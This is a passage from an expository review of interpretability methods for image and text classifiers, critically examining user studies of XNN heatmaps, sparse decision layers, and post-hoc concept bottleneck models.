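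The unaided score on gulls, 56 percent, is about what sorting them into four groups at random would give. One participant complained of "not many differences between the categories". With XNN, people matched the network on 72 percent of gulls, which is 1.6 more per batch of ten than without aid and one more than with a single ExcitationBP heatmap. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the rise over the unaided score as a 28 percent improvement, which is the relative increase. Measured from the level of random sorting, 72 percent is about a third of the way to a perfect match. The heatmaps evidently helped people see some of the network's distinctions, but they still missed most of them.

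The researchers had expected the cells to be difficult too, but people soon sorted them almost as well as the network did, which left XNN little room to help. One participant said that some cells had "dendritic outgrowths that made them obvious". The single heatmaps seem to have made people slightly worse at the task, which accounts for part of XNN's significant advantage over them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that in many of the team's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust but did not improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

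Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how much the heatmaps helped them. On gulls, single heatmaps and XNN raised confidence by similar amounts, although XNN improved the sorting much more. On cells, people were slightly more confident with XNN than with a single heatmap, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). When the researchers asked at the end which of the two had performed better, people favoured XNN (p = 0.0049).

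### Practice, coloured numbers and controls

The unaided stage always came first, so some of the rise from 56 to 72 percent may come from practice on that first batch of gulls. The comparison between XNN and the single ExcitationBP heatmap is more reliable, because the order of those two stages was random. The comparison with DeepLIFT is less reliable, because it involved different people, who saw the heatmaps only in their second stage.

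A more serious problem is that the XNN stage also showed a number above each heatmap. This was the x-feature's contribution to the network's prediction, in red if positive and blue if negative. The contribution depends on the x-feature's weight, which differs from class to class. Suppose an x-feature is usually positive and has a weight of 2 for the western gull and −2 for the herring gull. Its number will then usually be red on birds that the network classifies as western gulls and blue on those it classifies as herring gulls.

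With seven such numbers per photograph, a person could match the network's predictions fairly well by grouping photographs with similar patterns of red and blue, without looking at the birds. The single heatmap offered no comparable pattern. The results don't show that people did this, but the study can't rule it out because it had no stage with the numbers alone. A stage with the seven heatmaps and no numbers would have been just as useful.

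The on-screen controls also differed. In the XNN stage, people could switch between the seven heatmaps and open selected images side by side with all their heatmaps. Such details can greatly affect accuracy. In a later study by the same team, which used a different type of explanation, accuracy rose from 66 to 86 percent after the researchers added arrows pointing out similar images. That 20-point rise is twice the gap between XNN and the single heatmap on gulls. *Interactivity x Explainability*, a study of 24 people who used explanations in a bird identification task, found that interactive controls helped people reach relevant information quickly but also caused difficulties.

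### Better sorting is not the same as understanding the network

Scoring people against the network's predictions made sense because the aim was for them to understand the network. But when a network is usually right, people who simply learn to recognise gulls will also agree with it most of the time. The heatmaps may have taught them where gulls differ, perhaps on the head or the wing, but not how this network combines those differences. Learning where gulls differ would still be useful, and the team also wanted XNN to teach people things a network has learned that they don't know, but this is different from understanding the network.

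The network's mistakes would show whether a person has learned about gulls or about the network. If the network mistakes a herring gull for a western gull, a person who has learned about gulls will put the bird with the herring gulls, while a person who has learned about the network will put it with the western gulls. The average purity over all images does not distinguish these cases. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* acknowledges the problem and proposes giving people several networks of differing accuracy and asking them to predict what each will do.

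Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, came closer to such a test. They showed 100 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy the classifier would score higher. Participants could not answer just by knowing the species. The study compared ordinary heatmaps with diagrams of several image regions, each sufficient for a confident classification. The diagrams also showed how far the classifier's confidence fell when a patch was missing. Accuracy rose from an average of 57 percent to 86 percent with the diagrams, while single heatmaps did no better than no explanation. The study did not include XNN, so it is still unknown whether its features help people make such predictions.

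### Naming the heatmaps

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Mandana Hamidi-Haines and her colleagues at Oregon State asked five annotators to decide what the x-features showed for twelve bird species, each with its own XNN of five x-features. The sorting study did not include this question.

For each photograph, the researchers showed annotators heatmaps for only the smallest set of x-features that made up at least 90 percent of the positive contributions to the score. For example, if the contributions are 30, 8, 2 and −5, the positive total is 40, and 90 percent of it is 36. The two largest contributions add up to 38, so the annotators see two heatmaps. Across 691 photographs, this rule left 1,502 heatmaps, or about two per photograph.

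The rule keeps the work manageable, but it excludes all evidence against a species. A network might distinguish two similar terns mainly by a mark that one of them lacks, and the explanations could never include the mark's absence.

The annotators worked through one species at a time. They saw all its heatmaps together, without being told which x-feature had produced each one. They could create and merge groups, move heatmaps between them, give them names such as "eye" or "open wing", and leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them. The researchers asked them not to make groups for only one or two images, and later removed the few groups that small. The explanation of a photograph is the set of names given to its heatmaps.

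### Heatmaps that nobody could name

In most species, the annotators left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the heatmaps unnamed. They named at least one heatmap for the large majority of photographs, but most annotators named every heatmap for fewer than half of the photographs. These results are consistent with each other. If 30 percent of heatmaps are unnamed and a photograph has two, the chance that both are named is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, and the chance that at least one is named is 91 percent.

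The annotators tended to leave the same heatmaps unnamed. The largest share of heatmaps had names from all five annotators and the next largest had names from none, so pooling their work hardly improved the coverage. Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others were understandable, but too few heatmaps resembled them to form a group, which more photographs would fix.

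The researchers suggest that one strong x-feature usually dominates the decision and that the others are too weak to form recognisable concepts. If so, the unnamed part of an explanation would matter less. But the 90 percent rule had already removed the weakest features, and in the example above, the second heatmap accounts for a fifth of the positive score, which is a lot to leave unexplained.

A heatmap without a name is also ambiguous. If it lies on the background, the classifier may be using the background, as the chest X-ray classifier used printed letters, or the heatmap may be wrong. The researchers reasonably treat such heatmaps as possible warnings about the classifier, but the naming alone does not show which explanation is correct.

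### One feature, several concepts

For the downy woodpecker, a single x-feature marked a red spot on males and stripes on females. The naming study measured how common such mixing is using two kinds of purity. Concept-to-feature purity measures whether the heatmaps that a person grouped under one name came from the same x-feature. Feature-to-concept purity measures whether the heatmaps from one x-feature all received the same name.

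The two can differ sharply, as in these invented cases with 30 named heatmaps each:

| Case | Names for feature 1 | Names for feature 2 | Concept-to-feature purity | Feature-to-concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature carries two concepts | 12 "eye", 8 "wing" | 10 "tail" | 30/30 = 1.00 | 22/30 = 0.73 |
| Two features carry one concept | 20 "eye" | 10 "eye" | 20/30 = 0.67 | 30/30 = 1.00 |

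When one feature carries two concepts, each name identifies a single feature, but that feature could have either name. When two features carry the same concept, each feature has only one name, but that name could refer to either feature.

In the real data, concept-to-feature purity ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 over the species and annotators, and feature-to-concept purity from 0.30 to 0.86. The averages over the twelve species are 0.71 and 0.57. (The paper prints lower overall averages, apparently because it divides the sum for twelve species by thirteen.) These are the results for half of the species, averaged over annotators or pairs of annotators:

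| Species | Concept-to-feature purity | Feature-to-concept purity | Agreement, one-to-one | Agreement, splits allowed | Matched groups with equivalent names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Black-capped vireo | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Northern fulmar | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Green jay | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
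| Laysan albatross | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Common tern | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| All twelve species | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

An average feature-to-concept purity of 0.57 means that if the researchers had given each x-feature its most common name, that name would not have matched the annotator's judgement on about 43 percent of the named heatmaps, and on most of them for the Laysan albatross. The average excludes heatmaps that nobody could name, so it overstates how interpretable the features are.

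The names in this study belong to individual heatmaps, so to explain a new photograph, somebody has to look at its heatmaps and decide which concept each one shows. This undermines the idea that each feature has one fixed name, such as "red forehead", and that a reader only has to check how strongly it is active.

A feature can score low without merging unrelated things, however. An annotator who divides "wing" into "open wing" and "closed wing" lowers the feature-to-concept purity, even if the x-feature highlights the wing in every photograph. People differ in how finely they divide the same material. For Brewer's blackbird, the five annotators' scores ran from 0.49 to 0.79, although they all saw the same heatmaps. The researchers also point out that a photograph often has only two or three significant features, while annotators usually formed more concepts, so some features had to cover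 several.

High scores need similar caution. The 60 fulmar photographs produced only 73 heatmaps. If the same x-feature was the strongest in every photograph, it supplied 60 of the 73, and concept-to-feature purity would have been at least about 0.82 however people grouped the heatmaps. The actual score of 0.90 would then be only a little above that minimum.

### How far the annotators agreed

The researchers measured three differences between every pair of annotators: which heatmaps they named, how they grouped them and what they called the groups.

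The two people largely agreed on which heatmaps to name. The number of heatmaps both named, divided by the number at least one named, averaged 0.79.

The researchers compared two people's groupings by finding the best match between their groups, ignoring the names. In one example, an annotator had groups called "wing" (34 heatmaps), "eye" (13), "beak" (12), "head" (5) and "head and wing" (5). Another had "open wing" (28), "eye" (20), "nose" (7), "beak" (4) and "lower body" (4). The two annotators had 56 named heatmaps in common.

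If each group can match only one of the other person's groups, the best match pairs "wing" with "open wing" (23 shared heatmaps), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7). The agreement is 42 out of 56, or 0.75. But one person may have divided the bird more finely than the other. If a group can match several smaller ones, the larger "eye" group can also match "head" and "head and wing", and the "beak" group of 12 can match both the other person's "beak" and "nose". This raises the agreement to 54 out of 56, or 0.96.

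Across all pairs and species, agreement averaged 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 with splits allowed, so most of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the heatmaps. The researchers see reason for optimism about a shared vocabulary for explanations. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to two recognition tasks and again found significant agreement between participants.

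These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. They cover only the heatmaps that both people named, so they leave out the most confusing ones. They are also not corrected for chance agreement. If nearly all the heatmaps of a species look alike, two people who each put almost all of them in one group will agree almost perfectly without making any fine distinctions.

The names matched less well. With one-to-one matching, an average of 57 percent of the matched heatmaps came from groups with equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The share rose to 98 percent when the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name covers part of the other, but this test is lenient, since it treats "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible. The researchers conclude that the exact words "should not be trusted", partly because some people name a heatmap after its brightest spot while others take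 the dimmer areas into account, so one person can call a heatmap "eye" and another can call it "head and wing".

### The vireo's eye

The researchers used the names to summarise why a network classifies a whole species as it does. They counted how often each set of names occurred for a single annotator. For the green jay, 65 percent of photographs had the explanation "throat" and "forehead", and another 18 percent had "throat" alone. The crested auklet had no dominant explanation, because "crown", "wing", and the pair "beak" and "wing" each accounted for 25 percent.

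The most striking result was for the black-capped vireo, where the explanation for 45 of the 51 photographs (88 percent) was just "eye". The researchers say that the network "only looked at the eye area". They add that this might lead a practitioner to doubt the classifier's robustness, or teach an expert that the eye is enough to identify the species. XNN was meant to make this kind of short statement about a whole class possible.

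But the summary is less complete than it looks. The 51 photographs had 81 heatmaps in total, and only one photograph has two different names in its explanation, so most of the other extra heatmaps must have repeated a name that the photograph already had or gone unnamed. The summary seems to omit an unnamed heatmap whenever another heatmap of the same photograph has a name. Some of the 45 explanations that read "eye" may therefore leave out a feature that the annotator could not identify.

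Another annotator might not have written "eye". For the vireo, pairs of annotators agreed well on the grouping (0.86), but only 35 percent of the matched heatmaps had equivalent names, and for at least one pair none did. The word matters because a male black-capped vireo has a red eye with white "spectacles" on a black head. "Eye" could refer to the red iris, the white ring or the boundary between the white and the black, and each would suggest something different about what could fool the classifier.

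If all five annotators had written "eye", they would have agreed only about where the heatmap is bright. They had no way to check whether ExcitationBP, the method that produced the heatmap, marks the places the network relies on. Sixt and colleagues tested methods of this family by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer. This ruins the network's decisions, but many of the methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Five people could therefore agree on "eye" for a network that no longer recognises vireos. These heatmaps also tend to follow strong edges, so one would expect them to be bright at a white ring on a black head, whatever the network uses.

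*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps more favourably. It argues that they show what information from the input the network used in its decision, and that they should not be read as scores of how important each part was. Even on this interpretation, a bright eye would not show that the eye mattered more than the rest of the head.

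The direct test is to cover the eye and see whether the vireo score falls, then show the network only the eye and see whether the score holds. Both steps are necessary because more than one part of a picture may be enough for the network to recognise the bird. Shitole and colleagues searched ImageNet photographs for small regions that on their own preserved at least 90 percent of the classifier's original confidence. About 30 percent of the photographs had two or more such regions with little or no overlap. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different parts were each enough. If the vireo's black cap is also enough, the network will still recognise the bird with its eye covered, and "eye" correctly names only one of the parts it can rely on.

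## Refitting the last layer with a few existing features

XNN makes new features, which people then have to interpret from heatmaps. A simpler way to shorten an explanation is to use fewer of the features the network already has. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) leave the network unchanged up to its last list of activations, which they call deep features. They refit only the final layer, which adds up these features using separate weights for each class, so that most of its weights are zero. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, normally uses all 2,048 of its deep features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the new layer, it uses 20 to 30 per class.

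"Sparse" here means that few features have a non-zero weight for any one class. The layer may still use most of the 2,048 features, because different classes need different ones. All classes share the same pool, so a single feature can count towards both "goldfinch" and "siskin", whereas XNN learns separate features for each class. There are also no hidden layers between the features and the score. The drawback is that the method uses the features as they are, so a selected unit may respond to both red foreheads and red berries.

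### The elastic net

To find the new weights, Wong and colleagues use the elastic net, a standard statistical method. For a single numerical output, it minimises

½ × average of (estimate − target)² + λ × [α × sum of |weight| + ½(1 − α) × sum of weight²],

where the average runs over training examples and the sums over features. Before fitting, they rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that the penalty treats all features alike. For classification, the squared error gives way to the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

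The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the absolute values of the weights and their squares. The absolute-value term shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones, so it reduces weak weights to exactly zero. The squared term shrinks a weight less strongly as the weight gets smaller, so on its own it would leave thousands of tiny weights. It is included because it makes closely correlated features enter the layer together, where the absolute-value term alone might select one of them arbitrarily. With α = 1 the method is the Lasso.

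In an invented example, three uncorrelated features would have weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 without any penalty. With α = 0.99, the elastic net gives these weights:

| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The table goes from a dense layer at the bottom to an empty one at the top, a series statisticians call a regularisation path. Wong and colleagues compute 100 such layers, starting with a λ just large enough to remove every feature and lowering it in steps to a thousandth of that value. Existing software could not handle a problem as large as ImageNet, so they wrote their own, which computes the whole path in about six hours on one graphics card. They then choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images is within 5 percent of the best. This threshold is a matter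 of taste, and another user could pick a different layer.

### What the smaller layer costs

The researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet and on ten kinds of scene from the Places collection. They also tested versions of the language model BERT that judge whether a film review is positive or whether a comment is toxic, obscene or insulting. They measured accuracy with the whole layer, with only the strongest weights (ten per class for images, five for text), and with only the remaining weights:

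| Task | Dense: all | Dense: strongest | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: strongest | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places, ten scenes | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
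| Insults | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

The sparse layer scored less than two points lower than the dense one on ImageNet, film reviews and toxic comments, and nearly six points lower on the scenes. The toxic-comment classifiers needed fewer than ten features per class. The sparse layer did better than the dense one on insults but worse on some rarer categories. On threats, a second comment classifier fell from 77.5 to 69.0 percent.

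The "strongest" columns show why the layer needs refitting. For film reviews, the five features per class with the largest weights in the original dense layer classify barely better than chance, while all the others together do almost as well as the full layer. Presenting those five as the explanation would therefore misdescribe how that classifier works. In the sparse layer, the strongest features account for nearly all of the accuracy on most tasks.

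### Why selection failed for XNN and worked here

Qi and colleagues had concluded that picking a few existing units could not explain their bird classifier, because Lasso reproduced its logits so badly. The penalty can't account for the different outcome, because the default α in the code for the sparse layers is 0.99, which makes their elastic net almost a Lasso.

One difference is the number of features. Lasso kept an average of eight units per species in the main comparison with XNN, compared with 20 to 30 per class here. But Lasso still did much worse than XNN when it kept 232 units, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation.

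The layer probably matters more. Lasso selected features from a layer that was not the last one before the logits. ResNet-50's deep features come directly before the logits, so a weighted sum of all of them gives the logits exactly, and the sparse layer only has to approximate that sum.

The targets also differ. Lasso had to reproduce the logit for one species, and any gap counted as error, whereas the sparse layer only has to give the correct class the highest score. If the goldfinch logit is 9 and every other logit is below 3, estimating it as 6 is a large error by XNN's measure but leaves the classification unchanged.

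No experiment varies the number of features, the layer and the target one at a time, but later work shows how much the number matters when the other two are favourable. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) limits the method of Wong and colleagues to five features per class, the same number as XNN has. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 58.0 percent on ImageNet and from 86.6 to 78.0 percent on the bird photographs that Qi and colleagues also used. The ImageNet layer still used 1,627 different features in total, so an explanation of the whole classifier would be very long even though each class has only five features. Selecting a handful of existing features therefore reduces accuracy considerably, even from the last layer, although selecting a few dozen works well.

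### Can people predict what the layer will do?

Wong and colleagues tested simulatability with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate distortions of its input, because the features of such networks are easier to visualise. The network's sparse layer averaged 39 features per class and had an accuracy of 57.7 percent.

Each task concerned one ImageNet class, but participants were not told which. They saw five features, drawn at random from those with a substantial weight for that class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image optimised to activate it strongly. The feature's coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, appeared below the image. Participants then saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the patterns in the synthetic images. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability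 for the hidden class.

The researchers ran ten tasks for each of 100 classes with each of the two types of layer, or 2,000 tasks in all. Five people did each task for four cents apiece, and the researchers combined their answers by a majority vote weighted by confidence.

| Layer shown | All tasks | Right photograph is of the hidden class | Right photograph is of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
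| Sparse | 63.0% | 72.2% | 57.3% |
| Dense | 35.6% | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The last column is the most informative. When the model gave its highest score to a photograph of something else, participants with the sparse layer still picked that photograph more often than not. They could not have done this by working out the class and looking for an example of it, a possibility that XNN's sorting study did not rule out. Hiding the class name also kept them from relying on what they already knew. Studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers now often have language models make the predictions instead, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can also bypass the explanations.

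People who understood all five features perfectly might still have scored near chance on the dense layer, because five features are a much smaller part of a sum with 2,048 terms than of one with 39. For this network, the dense layer's ten strongest features per class gave an accuracy of 29 percent, against 61 percent for the whole layer. Both layers use the same 2,048 features, so the near-chance result does not show that the dense layer's features are harder to recognise.

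The 63 percent also measures a fairly coarse skill. Participants ranked photographs for one class and did not predict which of 1,000 classes the model would choose. The three photographs were also widely separated when ranked for that class: one came from the top 0.01 percent of test images, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. The votes came from small groups, and individuals would probably score somewhat lower. But the task may have been harder than this suggests. The figures in the table imply that the right photograph showed the hidden class in only about 38 percent of tasks, which is surprisingly few if it was always among the top five of 50,000.

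### Fences, snorkels and an added word

The researchers wanted the sparse layer mainly to find faults. They examined, for example, a toxicity classifier known to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexual identity as signs of abuse, and a second version that its developers had trained to avoid this. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the 30 words that raised its activation most. In the first classifier's sparse layer, identity words made up 27 percent of the clouds for features that indicated toxicity. In the second, they no longer stood out in those clouds but made up 43 percent of the clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment, so the retraining had apparently reversed the bias.

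To check, the researchers took comments that the second classifier, with its sparse layer, had correctly called toxic and added the word "christianity" at the end. The classifier then labelled 74.4 percent of them non-toxic. XNN's kitchen lamps were never tested this directly. But the effect may be smaller than the percentage suggests, because the three examples in the paper start with toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 and drop by 0.03 to 0.06, which is just enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the change is due to the word's religious meaning.

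Crowdworkers looked at photographs from two ImageNet classes that strongly activated the same feature, and said what the photographs had in common and whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. They found a common pattern in 20 percent more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. Patterns in the surroundings included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences and water into photographs of other things, the model with the sparse layer classified the edited photographs as "ballplayer" and "snorkel", respectively.

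The sparse layer can also show which feature caused a mistake. A feature's contribution to the wrong class's lead is its activation times the difference between its weights for the predicted class and the true class. If the activation is 3 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the feature contributes 1.2. When the lead is smaller than that, setting the feature to zero puts the true class back ahead. Wong and colleagues say in the main text that over 30 percent of the errors can each be traced to a single feature in this way, but their appendix gives 26 percent, or 5,673 images, which fits the network's error rate better. Crowdworkers who saw a sample of these images agreed 71 percent of the time that the feature's pattern was present, against 17 percent for a randomly chosen feature.

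### A new classifier with the old features

All these findings describe the network with its new final layer. They may not hold for the original network, because the new layer isn't trained to imitate the old one. The code for *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (Wong and Santurkar, 2021) fits the new layer to the correct labels in the dataset. This rewards the layer for correcting the original network's mistakes, whereas XNN has to copy the mistakes of its decision network.

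Similar accuracy also does not show that the original and sparse layers make the same decisions. Two ImageNet classifiers that are right 74.0 and 72.2 percent of the time could agree on as many as 98 percent of the images or as few as 46. These two probably agree on close to 98 percent, since they share their features. For insults, the sparse layer's higher accuracy means that the two layers disagree on at least 4 percent of comments.

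The dense and sparse layers can also agree for different reasons. On the ten scenes, removing the ten strongest features for each class lowers the dense layer's accuracy by only two points, because its other features carry much the same information. Removing the sparse layer's own top ten reduces its accuracy to chance. Covering up whatever those ten features detect could therefore make the sparse classifier fail while hardly affecting the dense one.

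The new layer replaces the original one, so its listed features and weights give an exact account of the refitted network's last step. For someone who keeps the original network, the sparse layer suggests hypotheses to test on it. Wong and colleagues ran such a test with the toxicity classifier. The standard version called 62.2 percent of the same comments non-toxic once they ended in "christianity", so the weakness probably wasn't an artefact of the new layer. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the researchers had selected comments that the sparse version called toxic, and the standard version may have called some of them non-toxic even without the added word. It is also not entirely clear what "standard" means, because the dense layer in the released code is the least penalised one on the path, which is itself refitted.

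Later researchers mostly accept that they are building a new model, so they are free to change the features as well. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) selects 50 features, allows each class about five, and then retrains the rest of the network to suit that selection. QPM (2025) gives every class exactly five of the 50 features, with equal weight, and reaches 74.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 85.1 percent on birds. With five features per class, retraining thus recovers most of the accuracy that selection alone had lost. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the design to large general-purpose vision models. Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, object that a sparse layer may discard information the task needs. They instead train a final layer whose features and weights cannot be negative,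 and report accuracy at least matching that of ordinary networks on three image collections, including ImageNet.

With so few features, people can compare classes directly. In one QPM model, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features and differ only in the one for the head. From this, a reader could predict that the model will have trouble with a Doberman whose head is out of the picture, and it did classify one such photograph as a Rottweiler.

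## Explaining decisions with concepts named in advance

Someone has to look at images to name XNN's features or the units in a sparse last layer. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead start with a list of words such as "stripes" and "snow", so the reader knows in advance what each feature should mean. They find a direction for each word in the activations of a trained network, then fit a new classifier that uses only how far an image lies along those directions.

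An ordinary concept bottleneck model also has named features, but its training images need concept labels, which few datasets have. The post-hoc version needs about a hundred labelled images per concept, and they can come from another dataset. On bird photographs, the ordinary model needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy. However, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the ordinary version, found that concepts read out of a finished network were less accurate than concepts the network was trained to predict. In one comparison, the correlation with the true concept values was 0.72 instead of 0.84.

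### From a word to a direction

To find the direction for "stripes", the researchers pass 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the network and record the activations just before its final layer. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, finds a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept direction *c* is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. For a new image with activations *a*, the concept's score is

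*s* = (*a · c*) / (*c · c*).

Suppose a network has only three activations, and the directions are (1, 1, 0) for "red" and (1, −1, 0) for "striped". An image with activations (3, 1, 2) scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for red and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for striped. The third activation affects neither score, so the new classifier cannot use the information it carries.

If the network is CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space, the researchers can use the vector for the word "stripes" as the direction, without needing labelled images. They took suitable words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as that cats have whiskers. CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

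The last step fits a linear classifier to the concept scores by minimising

average of loss(*w · s* + *b*, correct label) + λ / (number of concepts × number of classes) × penalty,

where *s* is now the list of all the scores, *w* and *b* are the weights and constant for each class, and the penalty is the elastic net of the previous section. In a classifier of skin lesions, blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks had the largest weights for "malignant", which agrees with what dermatologists look for. Like the sparse layer of Wong and colleagues, this classifier learns from the correct labels and not from the original network's outputs.

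### What the words leave out

If the concepts are not enough for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual term. They keep the concept weights fixed and fit a second linear classifier, *r · a*, directly to the activations. The final score is *w · s* + *r · a*, plus constants.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
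| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Everyday objects in scenes | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| 200 bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, first collection | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures are accuracies, except that the everyday objects are scored by mean average precision and the skin lesions by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Eight concepts were nearly enough for the first collection of skin lesions. The researchers say the same of the second, but the score there fell by 0.085. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100, where the 170 concepts were too coarse to separate the classes. Using 527 concepts from CLIP instead raised the accuracy to 0.600.

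The residual recovers most of what the concepts lose, but this isn't evidence that the concepts are good. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the activations, and so is any weighted sum of the scores. In the example with three activations, weights of 2 for red and −1 for striped are equivalent to weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 0 on the activations. If the original network's weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 2, a residual with weights 0, 0 and 2 restores its score exactly. If the two concepts were nonsense and had zero weight, a residual with weights 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would also restore it exactly.

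The explanation's value depends on how much the residual contributes to the predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual corrects wrong predictions and leaves confident ones unchanged. It therefore acts where the named concepts fail, and the reader gets no explanation of those corrections. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 16 points, so at least 16 percent of the images are labelled correctly only because of it. The researchers acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and that a concept's net effect may then differ from its listed weight.

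### Deleting a concept

Named features should make a classifier easy to correct. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a misleading pattern, such as keyboards that always appeared with a cat, and tested them on keyboards without cats. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers each worked through nine such cases. For each case, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without seeing how their choices changed the accuracy.

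| Change to the classifier | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Participants' deletions | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Best deletions, chosen using test images | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Participants deleted between three and four concepts per case and took 34 seconds on average. All 30 improved the average accuracy. They could do this by knowing that a keyboard has nothing to do with cats. The study therefore shows that the concept names were useful, but not that people could predict the classifier's decisions. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted the known misleading concept and rescaled the other weights. This raised accuracy by 9.3 points with concepts only and by 5.8 points with the residual, which can still carry information about the cat.

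In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, broadly reproduced the accuracy results but not these gains from editing. Deleting the known misleading concept changed accuracy only from 86.37 to 86.39 percent. In their user study, deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2 to 73.3 percent. The participants' judgement probably doesn't explain the drop, because even deletions chosen to do best on the test images lowered accuracy to 74.7 percent. The replication's classifiers started about 20 points higher than the original ones and may have relied much less on the misleading concepts. Until someone explains that difference, the editing results are weak support for the method.

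### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can contain information that the concept's name does not mention, which researchers call leakage. In this invented example, a classifier has to separate siskins from sparrows using only the concept "red forehead":

| Photograph | Red forehead? | Score for "red forehead" |
|---|---|---|
| Siskin 1 | No | 0.22 |
| Siskin 2 | No | 0.18 |
| Sparrow 1 | No | 0.06 |
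| Sparrow 2 | No | 0.04 |

The concept "red forehead" separates the siskins from the sparrows even though none of the birds has one. The siskins' yellow feathers are a little closer to red than the sparrows' brown ones, so the rule "siskin if the score is above 0.12" gets all four right. The explanation would list "red forehead" as evidence for a siskin, and the reader would learn something false about siskins.

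Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced this effect with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset with no fours or fives. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even, and was right 69 percent of the time. The true concept values were always "no", so predictions based on them would have been no better than guessing. The scores, however, depend on how far a digit lies from each concept's boundary, so they carry some information about its shape.

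Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. With the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts, the best possible area under the ROC curve is 0.875. A model that learned the concepts and the task together reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

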